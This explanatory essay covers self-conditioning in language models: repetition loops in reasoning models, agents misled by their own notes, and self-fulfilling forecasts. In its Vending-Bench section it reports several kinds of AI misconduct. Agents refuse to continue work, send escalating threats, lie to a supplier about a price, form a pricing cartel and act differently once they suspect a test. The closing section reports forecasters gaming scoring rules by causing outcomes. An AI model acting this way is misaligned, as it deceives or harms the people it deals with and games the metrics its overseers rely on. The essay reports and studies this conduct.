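Errors in the user's turn can also lower a model's accuracy. Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when a wrong answer appeared in the assistant's earlier turns and by 39% when the user suggested it. The user's message introduced the wrong answer with "I think the correct answer is", which may have invited agreement.

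A proper test of whether authorship matters would compare a model's real mistakes with equally plausible mistakes by another model, both placed in the assistant's turns. It would also have to account for a model's own mistakes tending to occur on problems it finds hard. Nam and colleagues noticed this difficulty in their training experiment, where models that had learned to resist planted errors didn't reliably get better at recovering from their own wrong attempts, perhaps because they couldn't solve those problems in the first place. Whether a model can recognise its own mistakes as its own is a separate question.

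By the two-part test, self-conditioning is at most partly a problem of self-reference. The harm remains when someone else writes the errors, which suggests an ordinary failure. But a model that had learned human transcripts perfectly would still imitate a careless author after seeing errors, and because its outputs are sampled, one chance error can start this process without anyone planting it.

### Errors in an agent's history

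To see whether the effect matters outside arithmetic, Sinha and colleagues read existing notes on agents' failed runs, looking for cases where an agent repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (research questions for a general assistant).

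These figures are only suggestive. An agent that keeps rewording a useless search may be imitating its earlier searches, or it may be unable to generate a different approach. Telling these apart would require changing the history and rerunning the agent, as in the running sum. Sinha and colleagues note that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

In a running sum, correcting the last total corrects everything that matters. But an agent's error may also have changed a file or a booking, and deleting or correcting the error in the agent's context would then remove the record of what it needs to fix.

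In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over planning tasks from another model, which had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. The new models got 50% of the next few entries right, counting the wrong one if it was among them. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, accuracy fell to 44%. Leaving the error visible and adding a note with the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content. The rewritten history may have done harm by making it look as if the entry needed no more work.

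## Repetition loops in reasoning models

A model that copies its earlier mistakes in a running sum still writes a new total each turn. In the extreme case, a model repeats one sentence until it runs out of tokens.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, drew wide attention to repetition loops in GPT-2. They gave the model the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and generated the rest with beam search, which looks for a continuation with a high overall probability. The model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They also found that the vast majority of phrases, even random ones, become more probable each time they appear.

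In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by feeding a model up to 100 copies of the same sentence. After a single copy, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens had become more likely. Their probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Probability rose fastest for sentences that started out likely, which are the kind that greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) tends to produce. In the encyclopedia articles used to train the model, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the previous one.

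Part of the mechanism is known. A model's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and some, called induction heads, specialise in copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that if the current token has appeared before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely. In-context learning also depends on these heads, and the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repetition as an uncontrolled form of in-context learning.

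Researchers disagree about whether the root cause of repetition loops is repetition in the training text or something in the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models trained on the same text. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, with only the last two tokens as context. A small Pythia model ended up repeating a single token from 43% of the starts, compared with 5% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The training text therefore can't be the only cause, at least in this very artificial setting.

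### How often reasoning models loop

Looping became less of a problem as models grew and developers improved their training data, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on two years of problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. When they loosened the criterion to ten tokens and ten appearances, nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model needed several times.

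All nine models looped at low temperature. The table gives the share of looping responses at temperature zero for two families.

| Family | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, and its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% (the teacher) |

The second row is more informative because the OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, meaning they learned to reason from text it had written. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, but the smaller student loops about seven times as often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

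Models also tend to loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to give it.

Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer responses than the teacher model. So randomness seems to get a model out of a loop without improving its choice of next step.

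### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways a learning error can turn into a loop. One occurs when the right next step is hard to identify and the model has an easy alternative that makes no progress, such as restating the problem.

Suppose the teacher restates the problem with probability *p* and otherwise takes the right next step. There are *n* equally common situations, each with a different right step, and the student can't tell them apart. It therefore has to use the same probabilities in all of them: *q*₀ for restating and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the possible next steps. Its average training loss is

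$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

which is lowest when *q*₀ = *p* and every other *q*ᵢ = (1 − *p*)/*n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the student restates the problem with probability 0.3 and takes each of the five possible next steps with probability 0.14. Its total probability of moving forward is still 0.7, the same as the teacher's. But greedy decoding picks the single most likely step, which for the teacher is the right step, at 0.7, and for the student is restating the problem. Restating leaves the student's probabilities unchanged, so it restates the problem again. Three situations that the student can't tell apart are enough to cause this loop, since each next step then has a probability of 0.7/3, or about 0.23, which is less than 0.3. With two, each next step would have a probability of 0.35 and the student would move on.

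Raising the temperature helps because it makes restating less likely. With the same numbers, and if each step is one token, the chance of restating is 0.90 at a temperature of 0.2, 0.48 at 0.5 and 0.3 at 1. The chance of restating ten times in a row is then about 35% at a temperature of 0.2 and less than one in 100,000 at 1.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a maze-like task adapted from Bachmann and Nagarajan. A start point leads to a centre where five paths branch out, and the model has to write a walk to a goal at the end of one of them. At each step, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every step is easy to learn except choosing the right path at the centre, which is very hard.

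At temperature zero, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. The loops disappeared with shorter paths, which make the choice at the centre easier to learn. In a version where the training walks sometimes included wrong paths, a temperature of 1 raised the success rate to 72%, but the model's walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

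This mechanism does not involve self-reference. The student in the calculation loops even though it does not use its earlier output, while a perfect learner would not loop.

### Making the same mistake at every return

The other mechanism resembles what OpenThinker3-1.5B did when it had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made the same mistake several times, reaching a contradiction and starting again each time.

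In the maze version, the training walks choose one of the five paths at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner gives each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven, and they tended to lean the same way each time it returned to the start. Greedy decoding turns even a tiny preference into a fixed choice, so the model took its most-visited path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44% of walks. At every positive temperature tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time.

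The model can't be repeating its earlier choice only because it copies it from the context. Part of the bias must lie in what the model has learned. Pipis and colleagues tested this by looking at the model's second choice, which greedy decoding doesn't add to the context. The second choice was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with 80% for the first.

Greedy decoding also contributes to the loops. If all five paths were exactly tied, a program that broke ties in a fixed order would send even a perfect learner down the same path forever. The loops vanished when the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour paths that the walk hadn't yet tried. The model then had to use its own earlier steps to choose the next one, so in this case reading its own output prevented the loops.

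### Growing confidence

Once a reasoning model starts to loop, the probability of its most likely next token rises towards 1. Pipis and colleagues call this a catalyst because it makes the loop harder to leave, regardless of what started it. They group it with self-conditioning.

In the maze, the catalyst appeared only when the training data contained loops. A model trained without loops still shuttled between the start and the centre, but its probability of going back didn't grow. When the researchers changed one in every 1,000 training examples to a walk that only shuttled between these two points, this probability rose towards 1 as the loop continued.

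A perfect learner would do the same. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the centre with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3, while a looping walk always does both. The odds that a walk is looping start at 1 to 999, and each round trip multiplies them by 1/(0.7 × 0.3), or almost 5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of going back from the centre should be 0.30 on the first visit, 0.39 after three round trips, 0.84 after five and 0.99 after seven.

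The same reasoning applies to ordinary text. People very rarely repeat a sentence, but a page that already contains ten copies of one is quite likely to contain an eleventh. A model that confidently predicts another copy is therefore making a reasonable inference about the kind of text in its context. A perfect learner that sampled from its own probabilities would loop no more often than its training texts do, because it would rarely produce the first few repetitions. Looping becomes a problem when a learning error or a low temperature makes a model produce those first repetitions far more often than its training texts do.

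Common sampling settings can then make a loop impossible to escape. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that the chance of a loop surviving is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a 20-token sentence has reached a probability of 0.999 per token, the chance of one more copy is 98%, and the chance of 50 more is 37%, so the model will probably escape eventually. But many programs use nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to prevent degenerate text. It keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. With that threshold, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only candidate, so if every token in the repeated sentence is that likely, the loop can't end.

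Chen and Wang fed eleven small open models up to 200 copies of sentences and other short texts. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the loops were locked by the end, depending on the model. None were locked when the researchers kept all the tokens. In practice, a loop that isn't locked often continues anyway, because the model is nearly certain to repeat itself. When Qwen3-4B wrote tables, lists and other structured text at a temperature of 0.6, it looped until it hit the length limit in 59 of 360 outputs with its recommended settings, and in 53 with no tokens removed.

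Penalising repeated text can let a model escape a loop, but sound reasoning also involves repetition. One widely used penalty lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions.

### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long arithmetic, such as computing a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and others are puzzles with many steps to track, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The prompts include an instruction to write out every step.

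The researchers distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, which is longer than any of the answers should be. In a statement loop, whole sentences repeat, often as new attempts that begin with "But" or "Wait". The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 17.9% | 0.0% |
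| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, and no open model without reasoning training produced them in more than 3% of its responses. This fits the idea that models loop when an easy step is available alongside a hard one, because reasoning models learn from text full of backtracking and rechecking, which gives them many easy steps that make no progress.

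Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But Duan's figures suggest that the two findings are partly compatible, because statement loops become rarer as models grow within both families in the table. In Qwen3, numerical loops become more common, which obscures this trend in the total. The two studies also used different settings. Duan and colleagues ran these open models at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repetition, while Pipis and colleagues compared model sizes at temperature zero with no penalty.

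In a statement loop, the model seems to get stuck before it starts repeating itself word for word. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences in a response into 200 groups by the model's internal activity. Before the wording repeated, the model was already cycling through the same few groups while phrasing each sentence differently. Then it began repeating the same wording, and its uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a related failure called doom looping, in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing the same uncertain fact without settling it.

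Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped pattern of attention. In the model they examined most closely, most of the attention when predicting a token goes to the first few tokens of the context and the most recent 128 or so, which is normal. But when a loop has filled the recent stretch, nearly everything the model attends to there is its own repetition, and its attention to repeated tokens keeps growing. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to change the attention pattern and check whether the loop ends.

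The early signs also make some loops predictable. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell looping from normal text by the model's internal activity, and used it to give each sentence *i* a score *x*ᵢ. They then kept a running total

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

where *r* is the average score in responses that don't loop. The total stays near zero in normal reasoning and grows when high scores keep coming. An alarm goes off if it remains above a threshold for several sentences.

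Across eight models, the alarm went off before 64 to 76% of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24 to 34% of the responses that never looped. About half the test responses contained loops, and if only one in ten did, more than three quarters of the alarms would be false.

### Handing the text to another model

Pipis and colleagues tested whether a looping context traps any model that reads it, or whether a better model can carry on, as expected if the loop comes from a learning error in the student. They cut off two texts by OpenThinker3-1.5B at three points and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue them. One text came from the problem about eight-digit numbers and the other from a problem about pairing letters. The table shows how many of 50 continuations made progress at a temperature of 0.7, as judged by GPT-5.

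| Where the text was cut | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Letter problem, just before the final loop | 1 | 34 |
| Number problem, at the first contradiction | 19 | 50 |
| Number problem, at the start of the final loop | 10 | 34 |

With greedy decoding, the contrast was sharper. The teacher did not loop in any of its five continuations from each of the first two points, but all five from the third got stuck in the same loop as the student. By the third point, the text contained several rounds of the same failed argument, and Pipis and colleagues suspect that this repetition led the teacher to loop too.

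Two texts are a small sample, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off students' responses 200 tokens into a loop and had Qwen3-8B continue them with greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B continued the loop in 93% of cases. The researchers used only responses in which repetition made up at least 30% of the text, which excluded loops that the student had quickly escaped.

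The context alone therefore doesn't force a model into a loop, but once repetition has started, it can keep even a better model looping. By the two-part test, this effect doesn't depend on who wrote the repeated text. The teacher continued text that the student had written, and the models tested by Xu and colleagues and by Chen and Wang continued sentences that the researchers had pasted in. A perfect learner would also tend to continue a long enough loop, but it would enter one far less often. So the start of a loop looks like an ordinary learning error. Continuing the loop is a mostly sensible inference from repeated text, and it does harm because the model itself keeps adding to the repetition.

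Repetition loops can also spoil training. Yu and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, which works like on-policy self-distillation except that the teacher is a separate model. Loops weaken the teacher's guidance because the teacher also starts to assign high probability to the next repetition. After sixteen repetitions, the difference between the two models' predictions had shrunk by a factor of 63, leaving the student almost nothing to learn from. During training, the share of the student's responses that contained loops rose from 17% to 48%.

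A teacher model can go wrong even when no text repeats verbatim. *Muted Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher about 100 times the size of its student, after reading part of the student's reasoning, tended to extend that reasoning when it could have concluded it. The paper proposes hiding the student's reasoning from the teacher.

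## Agents whose outputs return through notes and through the world

A repetition loop needs only one unbroken text, but when an agent works for days, its words can also leave the context and come back later, as a line in a notes file or as a change in the world. Suppose an agent that runs a shop guesses that its cola has arrived and writes "the cola has arrived" in its notes. If it reads the line the next morning as a record of something it saw, that is self-delusion. If it orders cola again because its history is full of cola orders, it is copying a habit and may have no false belief. If its email persuaded a supplier to send cola, the crates in the storeroom are a real effect of its words, and it is right to believe they are there.

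Agents that play long games or run simulated shops have produced examples of all three. Most of the evidence comes from people reading logs, so it shows what happened more clearly than why.

### Gemini's search for tea

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. The model finished the game after 813 hours, and a second run with a fixed setup took 406.5 hours. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes the agent. A program read the state of the game from its memory and passed it to the model as text, because the model had trouble reading the screen. The model's actions accumulated in its context. Every 100 turns the agent replaced them with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. It also kept a list of goals.

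Most of what the agent read about its past was therefore its own account, and the turns that might have contradicted that account were gone. The map was an exception, because the program recorded each explored square automatically.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it. Google's report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where false statements like this get into the agent's goals and summaries, where they could take a very long time to undo. The agent once planned to make a guard move by walking into a house and out again. It also sometimes let its whole team faint, which costs half the player's money, to get transported out of a place it could have tried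 to walk out of.

This looks like self-delusion. "Bring the guard tea" would be good evidence if it came from a player who had talked to the guard, and a perfect learner of players' notes would trust it, since most people who write such notes have seen what they describe. But the idea of the tea came from the training data and was still in the model's weights, so the model could have made the same guess on meeting the guard again even if someone had deleted every mention of tea from the goals and summaries.

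The second run gives some support to this more ordinary explanation. Its prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and the model avoided several mistakes of this kind. This run also used a newer version of the model, so the comparison isn't clean. My best reading of the two runs is that the false belief came from the weights and the notes helped it last, but a proper test would wipe the notes and leave the prompt unchanged.

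As its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini also seemed to copy itself, tending to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, although it could accept a million tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal. The two problems probably make each other worse, since an agent with an impossible goal keeps making the same failed attempt, which fills its history with examples to copy.

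### What later players wrote down

Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream run by David Hershey of Anthropic, gave its models less help with Pokémon Red. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (December 2025) reports that a single false assumption in a note could delay Opus 4.5 for days, while a good note let it repeat a route competently. *A Year Late Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in one mansion, repeatedly making mistakes and writing them down. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The main reason seems to have been better vision, since it could see the floor switches that had stopped Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but it also quickly dropped approaches that weren't working.

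Hershey had also given Opus 4.7 a way to save screenshots. In one town it walked past the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, because it took the blue roof to mean a shop. Later it looked at its screenshot again and worked out that the building had probably been the Center. Because the screenshot preserved what the model had seen, the model could check its first interpretation, which a written note of "shop" would only have repeated.

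Stronger models tend to write fewer notes and draw more conclusions in them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 used its memory folder to record what the game's characters said. After 14,000 steps it had 31 files and was stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files, three badges and a page of lessons from its own failures. Lessons are far more useful than transcripts, but they are further from what the agent observed, so a wrong one can do more damage.

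The clearest case of a misread note is in the blogger qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The July 2026 test gave a model only screenshots and its own notes. Every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the history, but the notes came back unchanged on every turn. In an early run, a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns, despite receiving live screenshots, until the run had to end. qingze then added a rule to the prompt saying that the notes were the model's own past guesses and might be wrong.

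With that rule in place, Claude Fable 5 won its first badge in 1,785 turns. Its notes helped. After bumping into a ledge, it wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downwards, and it never tried to go up one again. The prompt had told the model to distrust its memories of Pokémon and trust only the screen and its notes, but some of the notes recorded things it had not seen. By turn 78 the model had already written down which creature the rival would choose. It also wrote down a parcel errand, with the city and the person to visit, 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel.

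The model had copied its memories into its notes, the one place where the rule allowed it to trust them. These memories were correct, so the copying did no harm, but an error like Gemini's tea could have entered the notes the same way. A note copied from memory should be trusted no more than the memory itself.

Memory is still a weak point in agents that play much harder games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents an open agent that finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, working directly from the screen in real time. Low-level control is no longer its main bottleneck, and its recurring failures suggest weaknesses in memory and in-context learning.

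### The shop that an agent declared closed

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. An agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It found suppliers, ordered goods by email, set prices, and sent instructions to a second agent that stocked the machine. It could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, though it sold nothing in its worst run. A person who tried the task once ended with $844.

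Many of the failures started with an ordinary misreading of a supplier's email. The email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, when they would come later in the day. The stocking agent then reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have fixed the problem.

Sonnet's shortest run shows how an agent can trust its own earlier statement over later evidence. After failing to stock the machine, Sonnet announced by email that the business was closing. The business stayed open in the simulation, so the daily fee continued. The fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but Sonnet trusted its own announcement and concluded that someone was stealing from it. It reported the theft to the FBI and refused to continue, saying the business no longer existed. Similarly, an agent that has guessed the wrong author for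 a paper can conclude that the library catalogue is wrong when it lists the correct one.

The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, looks more like a copied habit. At some point the model wrote that it was advancing to the next day but didn't call the tool that does this. It then wrote almost the same sentence for about 1,300 messages without ever calling a tool. To prevent this kind of copying, qingze designed the Pokémon program to discard any reply without a tool call and ask again, so that the model never sees an example in its history of an action that was described but not performed.

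Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from its failure because of a record it had not written. More than 800 messages after declaring the business dead, it reread a delivery email and found that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked and made some sales.

### Whether the failures came from a full memory

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down because their contexts had filled up. They compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token memory became full.

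| Model | Sales stopped | Memory full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | Day 71 | Day 57 |
| GPT-4o | Day 65 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Day 50 | Day 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 35 | Day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 25 | Day 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Day 15 | Day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 8 | Day 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and the paper concludes that growing input length can't be the whole explanation. The conclusion seems right, but the correlation is weak support for it, because it rises to 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro is excluded. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, because an agent that sends fewer messages per day will both fill its memory and fail on a later date.

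The gap for Sonnet is better evidence, because it kept selling for about 51 days after its context stopped growing around day 51. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a 60,000-token memory did worse than agents with smaller memories. This resembles the sliding-window result in the running sum and is just as hard to interpret.

A short memory also doesn't guarantee that a false belief will disappear. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery had arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier a demand every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After 77 days the original order had probably dropped out of the model's context, but each new demand restated the accusation.

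The best models no longer collapse like this. Andon Labs' successor benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with suppliers who may cheat or go out of business. GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into an average of $15,515, and the top models generally kept working at a steady rate with no sign of decline. The new benchmark's better tools for notes and reminders may explain some of the improvement.

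### When the agent's words change the world

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions in passing that current models still misremember prices all the time. To separate lies from mistakes, the company counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

One such lie shows how the same words can return to a model's context in two ways. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and had asked for a discount to $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price.

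The agent should now believe that it can buy soda for $1.00. The reply was a real effect of the agent's email, so it counts as evidence through the factor P(*o* | θ, *a*) from the prize-or-frog problem, where θ is now the price that the second supplier will accept. The reply doesn't show that the first supplier charged $1.00, because the second supplier was only responding to the claim. The agent would be deluding itself if it later read its own email as a record of past prices.

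An agent can also behave badly because it has correctly read the effects of its actions. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a contest in which several agents ran competing machines. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model correctly remarked that its pricing coordination had worked. This is an example of in-context reward hacking, in which a model uses feedback on its earlier outputs to raise a score while harming things its designers care about, without any change to its weights. Since the agent's beliefs are already accurate, the remedy has to change its goal or the actions it is allowed to take.

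When the words that change the world are a forecast, the forecast may even make itself accurate, which is the subject of fixed points.

### What the remedies suggest about the cause

If a false belief exists only in the context, a fresh context should remove it. If the belief comes back, it must have come from either the weights or the handover notes. Anthropic's *Harness design long running apps* distinguishes compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summary, from a full reset, in which a new agent starts from a structured handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed full resets because compaction wasn't enough to fix its "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work early as it approached what it believed was its context limit. A reset would help less with a false belief than with this reaction to context length, because the old agent can write the belief into the handover.

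Separate critics have a mixed record. In Zhang's setup, a second instance of Gemini read the same context as the player every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. Google's report attributes some of the player's fixations to this critic. That isn't surprising, since the critic had the same weights, including the same memory of tea, and read the same poisoned goals. Such a critic can catch an error that the player had the information to avoid, but it can't independently find out what the guard wants. Hershey later removed a similar critic from the Claude stream, and Opus 4.7 won without it.

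Marking notes as guesses comes closest to the correction recommended in the theory of self-delusion, because the model can then see how the text came to exist. qingze's rule is a sensible attempt, but Fable 5 is so much stronger than the small local model that its success is weak evidence for the rule. Such a label could also backfire, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave extra weight to an answer only when it took the answer to be its own. A direct test would give one model the same false note under two labels, "seen on screen" and "guessed". If the model trusted both equally, its trust would not depend on a mistake about the note's source.

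In theory, checking against the environment should work best, because self-delusion fades when the observations are rich enough to settle the question. It would have saved most of the failed shops. But the small model that believed it couldn't move got a new screenshot every turn, so the model also has to give the evidence more weight than the note.

An agent can also discount evidence because it believes it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised that it was in a test and recalled details of the published paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the benchmark's designers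 did plan for suppliers to fail and customers to demand refunds, but a closed supplier can't deliver even if the closure was planned.

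## Predictions that make themselves true

The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary machine in a story by Abram Demski. It forecasts whatever people ask about and learns from how its forecasts turn out. People act on its answers, so the forecasts change the events they describe. An intern points out that several answers to one question might each come true if the machine gave it, and that the machine would somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician suggests that the machine might never settle on such an answer and could keep cycling through answers instead.

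Much of what a language-model agent writes is also a prediction that the agent can help make true. When it writes "I'll run the tests next," it can make that true by running them. Similarly, the model's prediction of the next word helps determine that word.

### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper prints a machine's forecast of the probability of a bank run. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or more, many people withdraw their money and the probability is 0.8. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of a run after a forecast of *p*. A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. This example has two fixed points, 0.05 and 0.8. A forecast of 0.3 is wrong because the probability of a run after it is only 0.05.

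After a machine publishes a 0.8 probability of a bank run, it is right to treat a run as more likely, because the forecast itself has changed the odds. Depositors would react the same way to the same figure from another machine. But a machine that reads another's forecast can take it as given and work out what depositors will do. It needs its own answer before producing it if it is to allow for that answer's effect on depositors.

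If someone scores the machine by squared error, its expected loss is

$$f(p)\,(1-p)^2 + \big(1-f(p)\big)\,p^2 = \big(p-f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. At the fixed points the forecast equals the true probability, so only the second term remains. It is 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.05 and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8. A machine that minimises its loss will therefore print 0.05.

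That suits the depositors, but only by luck. If alarming forecasts led to a run with probability 0.98 instead of 0.8, the loss at that fixed point would be 0.0196, and the machine would do best by causing the run. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring fixed point is an extreme one, never a mixture of the others. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the unique best policy when forecasts have no influence. They also describe a bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Squared error ranks 60% last and gives 10% and 90% the same loss, although the difference would matter to depositors.

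A harmful self-fulfilling forecast can be hard to notice afterwards. King and Mertens (2023) observe that a true prediction is hard to fault and that a history of accuracy seems to recommend a predictor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a formal counterpart by showing how to find predictors that shape the data while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

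### Why the best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of predictions that influence their targets. They distinguish two properties that coincide when predictions have no influence. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would score better when each is scored on the data it would bring about. For a single probability forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

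Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 if nobody publishes a forecast, and 0.6 + 0.2*p* if someone publishes *p*. The only accurate forecast is the fixed point, 0.75. But a machine that minimises squared error will publish 0.83, because its expected loss is then 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the accurate forecast. After a forecast of 0.83, the coin will land heads about 77% of the time.

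Exaggerating can improve the machine's score because the penalty for error grows with the square of the error, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty. It also makes the outcome slightly more certain, which improves the score in proportion to the exaggeration. If the coin responds more strongly to the forecast, landing heads with probability 0.375 + 0.5*p*, the fixed point is still 0.75 but the best-scoring forecast is 1. The machine then announces that heads is certain, although heads comes up 87.5% of the time.

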